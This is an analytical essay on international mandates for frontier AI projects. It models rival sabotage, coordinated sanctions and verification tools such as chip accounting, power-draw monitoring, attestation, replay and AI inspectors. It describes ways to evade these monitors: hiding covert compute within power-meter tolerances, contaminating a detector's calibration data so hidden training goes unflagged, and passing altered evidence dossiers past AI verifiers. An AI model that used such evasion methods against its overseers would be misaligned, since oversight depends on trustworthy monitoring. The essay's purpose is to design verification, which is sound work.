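When K falls to 4, the rival threatens if π stays at 0.2, but not if the sponsor's disbelief lowers π to 0.13. The sponsor might not adjust that far, since it could reasonably decide not to dismiss a threat to bomb its data centers just because the rival has a good excuse to back down. More bluffs could also teach the sponsor to ignore a serious threat, a danger Delaney already sees in China's record of "final warnings".

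K includes more than domestic embarrassment, because a failed threat against an approved project could also annoy the governments that voted for it. If their displeasure added 3 to K while the excuse removed 4, K would be 7 and the rival would again keep quiet (5.0 < 5.6). A mandate could therefore increase or reduce bluffing, and the doubts about audience costs suggest that the domestic part of K may be small to begin with.

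The sponsor and the authorizing body might benefit more if they wait until a rival's leader has made a threat before offering a way to back down, such as a review of the rival's objections or a new safety condition. That would help a leader who already cannot easily back down, whereas a way out that everyone can see in advance also helps leaders who are only considering a bluff. But such surprises are hard to repeat, and if the body always offered a compromise when a state threatened an approved project, states would soon learn to make threats.

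### Attacks that have no audience

Public opinion can restrain a leader only if the public learns what the leader has done. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs implicitly require a free press, because citizens otherwise have no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. A government that secretly corrupts a project's training data has no public threat to back down from and no visible attack to defend. If it also controls its news media, its citizens may not hear of the sabotage even after the foreign press reports it.

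A mandate could make covert action more attractive to rivals. In *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), the political scientist Michael Poznansky argues that the principle of nonintervention, which states wrote into the United Nations Charter and other agreements after 1945, explains why the United States tried to overthrow some governments secretly and others openly. American leaders sent troops openly when they could offer a public legal justification, as in the Dominican Republic in 1965 and Grenada in 1983. Without one, as in Cuba in 1961 and Chile in the early 1970s, they acted covertly to avoid being seen breaking commitments they expected others to keep.

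If Poznansky is right, law changed how these leaders intervened more than whether they did. They had other reasons for secrecy, including fear of a clash with the Soviet Union, which are hard to separate from legal worries. Still, the analogy is a problem for supporters of a mandate. On Poznansky's account, a rival that could no longer plausibly claim self-defense against an approved project would turn to secret methods, which MAIM predicts it would prefer anyway. In the running example, secret sabotage likewise kept a net value of 2 under the mandate.

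That value applies only if nobody traces the sabotage, and secrets often come out. The computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges spread far beyond its target, and outside researchers analyzed it. Suppose that undetected sabotage costs 3, but a saboteur who is caught bears the same cost as an open attacker, which is 17 under the mandate. Sabotage then stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes about 14 percent. Without a mandate, when the sabotage averts 7 units of harm and an open attack costs 12, the threshold is 44 percent. A mandate could therefore discourage secret attacks too, if investigators had a fair chance of identifying the culprit.

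The assumption that exposure would hurt the rival as much as an open attack may be too pessimistic, because an exposed government can deny everything. If exposure added only the 5 units that the mandate adds to C, the chance of exposure would have to be above 40 percent. The sponsor may also keep quiet about the sabotage, because announcing it would create pressure to retaliate and reveal that its security had failed. However, in many autocracies the people who can punish a leader are senior officials rather than voters, and they may know about the operation from the start. It is doubtful that they would object on the ground that an international body had approved the target.

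The need for secrecy also limits what a rival can attack. A rival can't bomb a data center without anyone noticing, and a larger operation involves more people and leaves more evidence. The American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961 failed partly because President Kennedy cut back the air strikes to hide the American role. The Cuban army defeated the invaders at the Bay of Pigs within three days, and the American role came out anyway.

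Suppose the rival in the running example can choose between two secret plans under the mandate. Exposure again raises the total cost to 17. The small plan has a 20 percent chance of working, costs 3 and has a 5 percent chance of exposure, so it is worth 1.3 (5 − 3 − 0.7). The larger plan doubles the chance of success to 40 percent, but it costs 5 and has a 40 percent chance of exposure, so it is worth only 0.2 (10 − 5 − 4.8). The rival therefore chooses the small plan, and the project has an 80 percent chance of surviving.

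Sabotage that stays secret is also of little use for making demands. A sponsor that thinks its training run failed by accident will fix the fault and try again, with no reason to slow down or open its sites to inspection. To get concessions, the rival has to let the sponsor know who was responsible. It could do this privately, without the public finding out, but the sponsor could then publish the message and show it to every government that had voted for the mandate.

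## How authorization could coordinate other states

Governments that learn who attacked an authorized AI project still have to decide whether to respond. Many may dislike the attack, because it disrupts trade and could start a wider war. But a government that imposes sanctions alone loses business to countries that don't, and the attacker can concentrate its retaliation on that government. Each may therefore wait for another to act first, and the attacker may escape a punishment that most of them would gladly have joined. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane makes the general point that cooperation in the world economy can be valuable but is very hard to organize.

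The running example assumes that a mandate raises C, the rival's cost of attacking, from 12 to 17. A public vote could do this by changing what governments expect one another to do, even if none of them disapproves of the attack more than before.

### An example with three states

Suppose Brazil, India and Turkey all trade with the attacker. Each loses 3 if it imposes sanctions alone and gains 1 if at least one of the others joins in. A state that does nothing gets 0. The gain comes from taking part, perhaps through better relations with the sponsor. A state will therefore impose sanctions only if it thinks the chance that another state will join in is above 75 percent.

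| Each state's estimate that any one of the others will act | Chance of at least one partner | Expected value of sanctions | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | −0.44 | No |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | Indifferent |
| 60% | 84% | 0.36 | Yes |

The costs and gains are the same in every row. Each government acts if it expects the others to act and does nothing otherwise, so either expectation comes true if all three share it. Suppose they all vote for a mandate that declares an attack on the project unacceptable. Each sees how the others voted and knows that they saw its own vote. If this raises each government's estimate that the others will act from 40 to 60 percent, all three impose sanctions. A private promise from Brazil to India would do less, because Turkey wouldn't know about it.

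Cheap talk can work here even though it fails between the sponsor and the rival. A hostile sponsor gains by misleading the rival, but Brazil gains nothing by luring India into sanctions that Brazil doesn't intend to join. This would change if governments benefited from sanctions even without taking part, because each would then want to vote for the mandate and leave the punishment to the others.

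### Institutions and shared expectations

Game theorists call an outcome a focal point if people settle on it because each expects the others to. Two friends who lose each other in a department store might both go to the main entrance, though any other door would do as well. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) argue that international institutions can create focal points deliberately. They were replying to Mearsheimer, who had described their theory as concerned only with cheating. States that want to cooperate also have to agree on how to cooperate, and an institution can make one option stand out. Keohane had earlier written that the resulting changes in expectations "can exert profound effects on state behavior".

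Their best evidence on punishment comes from Martin's research on economic sanctions. She found that governments cooperated much more closely on sanctions when an international organization was involved. This correlation could be misleading, because governments may turn to organizations when they already agree, so she also studied individual cases. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain persuaded the other members of the European Community to impose sanctions. Through the Community, Britain could link the sanctions to a separate dispute over budget contributions, which gave it something to bargain with. The Community also reduced members' fears that others would profit from trade with Argentina.

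Outside the Community, Britain received significant support only from Commonwealth countries and the United States, which waited until fighting had broken out. Japan at first refused to impose sanctions. Since the United States was Britain's closest ally, friendship alone doesn't explain why the Europeans acted sooner. However, sanctions could be linked to budgets only because the Community handled many kinds of business, and a body that only approved AI projects would have less to trade.

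Keohane and Martin accept that an institution can't make much difference when only two states are involved and their interests are completely opposed. If all other states were indifferent to a fight between the sponsor and the rival, there would be no states for the vote to coordinate.

### Agreed limits and legal rulings

Citizens face a similar problem when a ruler abuses their rights. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats defending those rights as a coordination problem. A ruler who needs the support of only one of two groups can exploit one and share the proceeds with the other. If both groups agree in advance on what limits the ruler must respect and are ready to resist together, the ruler does better to respect them. The limits are then self-enforcing, and the citizens may never have to carry out their threat.

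A mandate could set a similar limit on attacks, but a rival could try to divide the states that supported it. Suppose the rival offers India a trade deal worth 2 if it stays out of any sanctions. India accepts because joining the sanctions would be worth at most 1. Brazil and Turkey can now rely only on each other, so each has to be more than 75 percent sure that the other will join, instead of 50 percent. The deal with India could therefore keep all three states from imposing sanctions.

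Ginsburg and McAdams (2004), in *Adjudicating in anarchy*, use focal points to explain why governments obey international courts that can't punish them. In 1872 a tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship built in Britain, during the American Civil War. Britain paid even though the tribunal had no way to enforce its order.

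Their explanation begins with the game Hawk/Dove, in which two states claim the same territory. Each wants the other to give way, but both consider a fight the worst outcome. They can avoid a fight by following a convention, such as deferring to whoever possessed the territory first. But conventions are often unclear, and the two states may disagree about the facts. A court can settle which claim the convention supports and provide evidence about the facts. Once each state expects the other to follow the ruling, defying it risks the fight that neither wants.

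This game may not describe an AI rival's situation. In the running example, the rival gains 5.5 by attacking (17.5 − 12), so it prefers fighting to giving way and has no reason to follow a ruling that favors the sponsor. The theory applies better to the third states, each of which wants to do what the others do.

### Political reassurance

Since at least the Gulf War, governments have acted as if failing to win Security Council approval for the use of force would harm them. Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, argues that approval matters because governments and citizens want political reassurance about the consequences of a military operation, and that the Council's legal or moral judgment has little to do with it. In his view, a Council decision gives them a widely accepted answer to whether the operation crosses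 "a limit that should be defended". Other states can then coordinate their response to American power without giving up beneficial cooperation with the United States.

Thompson thinks approval reveals something about the intentions of the state that seeks it, whereas Voeten's argument is about how the rest of the world will respond. If Voeten is right, a mandate from a panel of respected judges might do little to protect an AI project. A political bargain among the states able to punish an attack could protect it much better, even if the bargain had a weak legal basis.

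The mandate's wording would also matter, because permission to build a system doesn't establish how other governments will respond if somebody bombs it. To create the kind of limit that Voeten describes, the mandate would have to state that its supporters regard an attack on the project as an attack on their agreement. Naming the acts this covers would help, because states that agreed to punish a missile strike might still disagree about punishing someone for corrupting training data. Even a clear verdict may not lead to punishment. For example, the Council condemned Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor but imposed no sanctions.

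### When the attacker is a great power

Hurd (2014), in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, calls the Council the most powerful international organization in the history of the state system. The United Nations Charter lets it decide what threatens international peace and issue binding orders that affect domestic law. In 2001, for example, it required all governments to criminalize the financing of terrorism. It has also widened its authority by treating new problems, such as the trade in small arms, as possible threats to peace. In principle, it could therefore order every state to sanction anyone who attacked an authorized AI project.

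Hurd argues that in practice the Council's power also depends on agreement among its permanent members and on other states' belief that it has a right to be obeyed. He calls this belief legitimacy and distinguishes it from whether the Council deserves obedience. The Council can rarely force anyone to comply, so it relies on governments to impose sanctions and supply troops. Courts can block even governments that are willing to comply. After the European Union froze the assets of a Saudi man named Kadi because he was on a Council blacklist, the European Court of Justice annulled the measure for violating his rights.

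A permanent member that attacked an AI project could veto any punishment by the UN Security Council. Douglas Wilson, a British government lawyer who served at the UN, writes in the Lieber Institute's *A UK Perspective on the Use of Force* that the Charter lets permanent members "excuse themselves from the Council's authority". He thinks this was intended to prevent wars between major powers. To avoid a later veto, the Council could include sanctions against any attacker in the project's mandate. But a permanent member considering an attack could veto the mandate.

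States can still act without the Council. In *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026) consider how states, alone or in coordinated groups, might enforce rulings of the International Court of Justice by invoking duties that a state owes to all others. By analogy, a mandate could give every supporter a right to have the project left alone. An attack would then wrong all of them, so each would have a stronger legal argument for responding, though this would not make any of them less afraid to respond alone.

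The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that many states will condemn an attack without punishing the attacker. In March 2022, after Russia vetoed action in the Security Council, 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn the invasion, but most of them never imposed sanctions. The United States, the European Union and other allies did impose severe sanctions, but they already had close ties and had prepared their response before the vote. The sanctions also failed to end the war, though a rival considering an attack on an AI project would have less at stake than Russia did once it had invaded, and might be easier to deter.

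Nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to punish a great power by force, so other states would have to use trade, finance and technology. The attacker may have the advantage in those areas too. If Turkey relied on the attacker for AI chips, it might lose 1 by joining the sanctions instead of gaining 1. Turkey would then stay out however certain it was that Brazil and India would act, so a vote couldn't solve the problem by changing Turkey's expectations about them.

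It also takes more states to hurt a great power. Suppose ten willing states face the original costs and gains. If sanctions are worthwhile with just one partner, each state will act once it thinks each of the others has a 14 percent chance of joining. If sanctions require five partners, that threshold rises to about 61 percent. A large group of willing states that coordinates easily against a weak attacker can therefore struggle to coordinate against a strong one.

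### Projects without a mandate

A mandate that protects one project may make others more vulnerable to attack. Before any mandate exists, a rival can't be sure how other states would react to an attack on an AI project. Once governments have agreed to defend approved projects, the rival may conclude that nobody will defend the rest. It could even justify attacking an unapproved project as a way of enforcing the approval system.

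Suppose a smaller project that has never applied for a mandate could do the rival only 60 units of harm. With P at 0.35, an attack would avert 10.5 units, but C is 12, so the rival doesn't attack. After another project wins a mandate, the rival expects a weaker reaction to an attack on this one, and C falls to 9. The attack is now worthwhile (10.5 > 9), although the project hasn't changed. The rival may also become more suspicious of it. At the approval rates used earlier for a selective body, the chance that a sponsor without a mandate is hostile rises to 0.41, so P rises to 0.46. An attack would then avert 13.8 units and be worthwhile even if C stayed at 12.

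Supporters of MAIM might welcome this because it would put pressure on sponsors to accept limits. That is reasonable if every responsible sponsor can get a mandate. But under Security Council rules, a permanent member could veto the application of any country it disliked and then treat that country's project as unauthorized. A sponsor might also lack a mandate because the body was slow. McAdams's later article, *The Expressive Power of Adjudication*, argues that rulings can influence future disputants as well as the parties to a case. A first mandate could similarly lead governments to expect every other project to have one, including those started before the procedure existed. The body would reduce this danger if it declared that, during a transition period, lacking a mandate was no ground for attack.

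### Votes that unite the opposition

A public vote also shows a project's opponents how many of them there are. Suppose three governments would each help to sabotage the project or cut off its supplies, but only if at least one other joined in. If they have the same costs and gains as the three states above, they will act together after a divided vote that raises their estimates of the chance that each of the others will join from 40 to 60 percent. The sponsor could therefore win the vote nine to six and still be in more danger than if it had not sought authorization.

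The dispute over Iraq in 2003 is a partial precedent. While the United States and Britain sought votes for a UN Security Council resolution to support an invasion, France, Germany and Russia issued joint statements opposing it. The Americans and British gave up on the resolution and invaded anyway. The three opponents would have disliked the war even without a debate in the Council, but the campaign for votes gave them a common position to defend.

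A sponsor can reduce this risk by counting votes privately first. Wilson writes that most of the Council's real business takes place in its private consultations room. A sponsor that heard too many objections there could withdraw quietly. But private support wouldn't create a focal point, so the sponsor would eventually have to hold a public vote.

Even after a successful vote, states can disagree about what it authorized. The Security Council authorized force in Libya in 2011 to protect civilians, with Russia and China abstaining. Critics then accused the Western coalition of exceeding its mandate, and Russia cited Libya when it vetoed measures on Syria. Wilson finds the complaint surprising because the coalition had explained its plans privately beforehand. A similar dispute could arise over an AI project if the sponsor thought its mandate covered a more powerful successor system and other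 states disagreed. The dispute would give governments that had promised to defend the project an excuse not to.

### Ordinary data centers

Supporters of authorization could reply that clear categories would protect far more sites than they exposed. A rival that can't tell a dangerous project from a data center that runs shopping websites may attack the wrong one. If an international body classified both, the rival would have less reason to guess.

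Suppose a rival believes that one of ten data centers houses a dangerous project, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Attacking the right site would avert 17.5 units of harm, so an attack on any one of the ten would avert an expected 1.75. If the rival would lose 12 units in carrying out each attack, it would attack none of them. But if it would lose only 1.5 units in a cyberattack with the same chance of success, all ten would be worth attacking. If a classification then cleared eight sites, the rival would have no reason to attack those eight. The remaining two would each have an even chance of being the dangerous one, so a cyberattack on either would still be worthwhile, averting an expected 8.75 units.

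Clearing a ninth site would identify the dangerous project, which had been protected because the rival couldn't tell it from the others. The rival would then have reason to use the more expensive attack as well (17.5 > 12). Exposing the project therefore makes at least one attack more likely, which is good or bad depending on whether a preventive attack on it would be justified.

The rival also has to believe the classification. A vote doesn't show what a data center's chips are doing, and a sponsor could move a dangerous training run to a site the body had already cleared.

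### When coordination adds much to the cost of attacking

We can estimate how much a mandate adds to C through coordination by multiplying the chance that other states identify the attacker, the increase in the chance that they punish it together, and the rival's loss if they do. The values in the table are illustrative.

| Attack | Chance of identification | Increase in chance of joint punishment | Loss if punished | Added to C |
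|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike by a state that depends on trade with the others | 100% | 50 points | 10 | 5 |
| Covert sabotage by the same state | 20% | 50 points | 10 | 1 |
| Open strike, but few states are willing to punish it | 100% | 10 points | 10 | 1 |
| Open strike by a state that needs little from the others | 100% | 50 points | 2 | 1 |
| Open strike that the others would have punished anyway | 100% | 0 points | 10 | 0 |

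Only an open strike by a trade-dependent state produces the 5 units assumed in the running example, and even those prevent an attack only if the mandate also lowers P. If P is 0.25, covert sabotage with a 20 percent chance of success and a base cost of 3 would still be worthwhile, because it would avert 5 units at a cost of 4.

Coordination is most useful against a medium-sized power that trades with many of the mandate's supporters and can't hide its attack. The United States and China are much harder to deter this way. Each can veto Security Council action, retaliate against countries that depend on it, and probably find a covert way to damage the other's project. But neither is immune to economic pressure, and a broad coalition that included some of the attacker's main trading partners could still considerably increase its economic losses from an open strike.

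## Authorization with and without inspection

Even if other states' votes give a rival more to lose by attacking, a rival that fears hostile use and loss of control would still have at least four questions about the project that a mandate without inspection doesn't answer.

| What the rival wants to know | Why it matters | What could go on unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | More chips usually mean faster progress | The sponsor runs chips it never declared |
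| The purpose of each large run | Training a stronger model can shift power more than serving customers does | The sponsor trains a new model and calls it customer service |
| Whether AI does research autonomously | MAIM's supporters most want to deter a recursion | AI systems design the next model while people only sign off |
| Who can use the model's weights | Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model | The armed forces, or one faction in the government, have a copy |

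A mandate without inspection can still deter an attack. In the running example, it raises C to 17, and the difficulty of obtaining it may lower P to 0.25. Together, these changes would stop the attack (12.5 < 17). But the rival gets this evidence only once, on the day of the vote. In Bas and Coe's model, an observer that learns nothing new grows more suspicious over time. The rival in the example would attack once P rose above 0.34, even if the sponsor were obeying every term of the mandate, because the sponsor would have no way to show it.

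### Why states refuse inspection

Inspection could keep P down, but it can also help an attacker. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this side effect is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state might secretly arm, and the other might respond with war or its own arms buildup. A deal can prevent this only if monitoring detects cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the deal.

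When monitoring reveals nothing of military use, the state that could arm will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret weapons effort in a given period, λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, k is its cost and W is the gain from success. S is what the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, and also the most the monitoring state can offer for good behavior. δ is the weight on the next period.

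Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, S is 1 and k is 0.1. Monitoring then has to have a 36 percent chance of catching a secret effort in each period if success is worth 3, and an 86 percent chance if success is worth 5. A superintelligence would presumably be worth a great deal, so by analogy a deal about superintelligence would need very close monitoring.

The danger of exposure limits how close the monitoring can be. Suppose the dispute is worth 10, and that without inspections a conflict would give 7 to the monitoring state and 2 to the other. If success is worth 3, the deal survives as long as the inspectors' discoveries raise the monitoring state's payoff from conflict to no more than about 7.5. If success is worth 5, the limit is about 7.1. A greater temptation to cheat therefore calls for closer monitoring but also reduces how much exposure the deal can survive.

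In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always make a deal if monitoring had no side effects, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would see any cheating begin and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Debs and Monteiro blamed preventive war on hidden arming. Coe and Vaynman add that arming stays hidden because the monitoring state can't promise not to exploit what it sees.

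Iraq, one of their main cases, had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors might discover weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which their spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

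This pattern fits the theory well, but motives are hard to establish because a government that intends to cheat will also say that it fears spies. The Iraqi case is persuasive mainly because investigators later found that Iraq had little to hide.

### What inspectors would learn at an AI project

Coe and Vaynman expect the tradeoff to be milder when the inspected site holds few other secrets. Civilian companies own most large data centers, and the public already knows where many of them are. A sponsor could make inspection safer still by keeping military work out of the buildings it opens to inspectors.

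The model itself is harder to protect. An inspector with access to the computers might be able to copy the weights, which would give the rival the capability it had feared. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that US officials had evidence of Chinese-linked groups trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models, so an American sponsor would take this risk seriously. Inspectors would also learn which building held the largest cluster, where its power and cooling lines ran and how well the staff guarded its networks, all of which would help a saboteur.

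Better technology doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article on arms control, points out that a tool that helps a state check compliance may also help it gain a military advantage. The article mentions small satellites and AI as technologies that can be used for monitoring.

In the running example, suppose the project has a mandate and C is 17. Inspection lowers P to 0.20, but the rival also learns enough about the site to raise s from 0.5 to 0.9. The rival trusts the sponsor more but still attacks (18 > 17). If the inspection were thorough enough to lower P to 0.10, the rival would not attack even without the legal cost that a mandate adds (9 < 12).

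The table compares a mandate alone, inspection alone, and both together. It assumes that the rival learns nothing about the sponsor's intentions from the vote alone.

| Inspection | s × P × L | No mandate (C = 12) | Mandate (C = 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.35 × 100 = 17.5 | Attack | Attack |
| Partial, exposes a little | 0.7 × 0.20 × 100 = 14 | Attack | No attack |
| Partial, exposes a lot | 0.9 × 0.20 × 100 = 18 | Attack | Attack |
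| Thorough, exposes a lot | 0.9 × 0.10 × 100 = 9 | No attack | No attack |

The mandate changes the outcome only when inspection is partial and exposes a little. In that case neither would have been enough alone.

Suppose the inspectors never accuse a benign sponsor, and the initial chance that the sponsor is hostile is 0.30. For a clean report to lower P to 0.20, the inspectors must be able to catch 59 percent of hostile sponsors. To lower it to 0.10, they must be able to catch 88 percent. If they do find a violation, P rises close to 1, and the rival has a strong reason to attack a site it now knows well.

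These rates assume that a hostile sponsor breaks a rule while the inspectors are watching, so a sponsor that obeyed every rule until the system was finished would pass inspection.

### What a mandate adds to inspection

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the monitoring state can't credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. A mandate could make that promise more believable if the states behind it agreed to punish attacks on inspected projects especially harshly. A sponsor might then accept inspections that would otherwise be too dangerous. The threat of punishment would deter a missile strike better than the theft of model weights, because other states may never learn who stole them.

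A mandate can also supply consent to inspection. A sponsor may arrest a foreigner as a spy for measuring a data center's power supply without permission, but a mandate with inspection terms requires the sponsor to let him in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, and that other states could presume the refusal hides a more serious one. Without such a rule, a refusal is harder to interpret, since a sponsor may have innocent reasons to keep strangers out.

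Inspection results can also be ambiguous, because monitoring equipment will sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Without an agreed standard, a suspicious rival can treat any alarm as proof, and the sponsor can dismiss them all. The mandate could specify how many alarms justify a visit and how quickly the sponsor must explain them. It could also name a panel of engineers to hear disputes, which would give a rival an alternative to attacking when an alarm goes off. But a panel that took two months to decide would be of little use if a recursion could finish in weeks.

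The authorizing body could also employ the inspectors. They would report whether the sponsor was keeping the terms, and the rival would never see the floor plan. In the example, s would stay closer to 0.5. But the rival would have to trust people it didn't control, and a body full of the sponsor's allies would not reassure it much.

None of this strictly requires a mandate. Two governments could sign an inspection treaty with the same rights, standards and dispute panel without approving a project. The mandate itself adds the support of other states.

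### Counting chips and measuring power

In a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared work follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. They find that whistleblower programs and staff interviews are closest to ready, and judge that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

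Chip accounting is the simplest technical method. The sponsor declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors then visit to count the chips and read each one's unique identifier. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest also comparing a site's power use with what the declared chips should need, which could reveal undeclared chips. Sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips would provide another check. These methods measure capacity, so they can't distinguish a chip training a forbidden model from one answering customers' questions.

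Inspectors could stay on site to watch what the chips do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which states would accept continuous verification of chip use at declared sites. It compares this to the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance equipment and to the inspection of American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without a government inspector present. The draft would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that a site could run finished models but would struggle to train large ones.

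A person in the room can't see a computation, so several research groups have tested whether instruments can detect it. A power meter seems promising because every operation uses energy and the sponsor can't tamper with a meter it doesn't control. But the meter doesn't detect the number format, the voltage or the data, which all affect the energy per operation.

For example, suppose declared work fills half of a machine's capacity, and each declared operation could use from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy. The verifier has to allow for 1.4. A sponsor that gets the energy use down to 1.0 can use the remaining 0.4 for hidden work. If each hidden operation uses 0.8 units, the sponsor can hide work equal to 25 percent of the machine's capacity (0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8).

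In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the real ranges of power draw on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, even a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This bound assumes the cheater has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice, but Kimpson and colleagues also found a way to hide at least 41 percent. When the verifier could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9 percent, which would still be equivalent to 5,900 chips at a site with 100,000.

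### Telling training from other work

Instruments do better at identifying the kind of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Training was easy to recognize, partly because of the step that updates the model's weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips' own sensors instead. Of their 93 training workloads, 59 were disguised as something else.

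Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 GPU while it did permitted work, then flagged readings that looked different. With this method, the verifier doesn't have to guess how the sponsor will disguise its training.

| Test | Result on ordinary work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three of four disguises |
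| Rahman and Tajdari | 98% accuracy | As low as 43% caught for one unfamiliar disguise |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |

Kimpson's monitor also detected all 188 episodes in which the chip switched between permitted work and training, usually within three seconds. But the test model was tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters, and nobody tuned the disguises to beat this detector.

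The method also depends on clean recordings. If the sponsor secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording permitted work, the monitor may later fail to flag training. Adding 18 contaminated windows to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign of trouble.

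False alarms would add up at a large site. One alarm every 8.8 hours on one chip becomes about 1,100 an hour on 10,000 chips if the rate holds, though a single alarm is too little evidence to estimate the rate well. A verifier could wait until many chips raised alarms together, but someone would still have to decide how many alarms were too many. A mandate could set that kind of standard.

### Attestation, network taps and replay

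With on-chip attestation, the chip would log the code it runs and sign the log with a secret key built into the hardware. The verifier would check the signature and compare the log with the sponsor's declaration. Under a related proposal, chips would count their operations and stop at a licensed limit.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip counting still requires basic development. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a sponsor could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years to spread them widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Rivals may also distrust each other's chips, since a manufacturer could hide a flaw in the hardware.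 He argues for a standard closer to the IAEA's, under which tampering leaves evidence even if the equipment can't prevent it.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring a data center's cables instead of its chips. Their device would sit where the data center connects to the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The verifier receives only hashes, and the sponsor can watch the line that carries them to make sure nothing else leaks. Later, the verifier can pick some hashes and ask the sponsor to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check.

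This design addresses Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff because it lets the rival test the sponsor's claims without seeing the sponsor's secrets. It is still a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device. The design would make it hard to smuggle the results of hidden work out through the cables, but it would not stop the work itself.

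Random checks can be effective even when few records are false. If a fraction f of the sponsor's records is false, k checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one. If one in ten thousand is false, the chance falls to 27 percent, so the verifier has to decide how small a violation it wants to be able to detect.

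Replay would test whether training happened as the sponsor declared. During training, the sponsor saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data used between them. The verifier chooses a few intervals at random, a separate cluster reruns them, and the verifier compares the results with the saved copies. Both sides have to trust the cluster. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an unsolved problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

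The same idea works for a finished model's output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check that regenerates text with the same model and random seed, then counts the tokens (words or parts of words) that differ. Each mismatch could hide up to about 17 bits of stolen information if the model chooses among 100,000 tokens.

### AI inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could read a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the sponsor was following the rules. The idea, which they call speculative, is meant to give a "simple compliance verdict" without revealing code or classified material. If it worked, the inspector could check things a power meter can't, such as whether people or AI systems were directing the research.

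An experiment in managing computer networks gives some reason for caution about relying on inspection. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers judged six sound dossiers of evidence and 24 altered ones. The altered dossiers had four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated record or a summary passed off as raw output. Both verifiers accepted all 30 dossiers. A simple program with rules for those four defects rejected all 24 altered dossiers, but it would have missed any other kind of defect.

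The verifiers were small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, and a stronger one might do better. The task was unrelated to treaties. Even so, a sponsor's engineers would work much harder to fool an inspector than the experimenters did. The two governments would have to agree on who built the inspector, and the sponsor would worry that its reports might reveal secrets.

### What inspection would still miss

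All these methods apply to sites the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. A data center with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a state actively conceals it.

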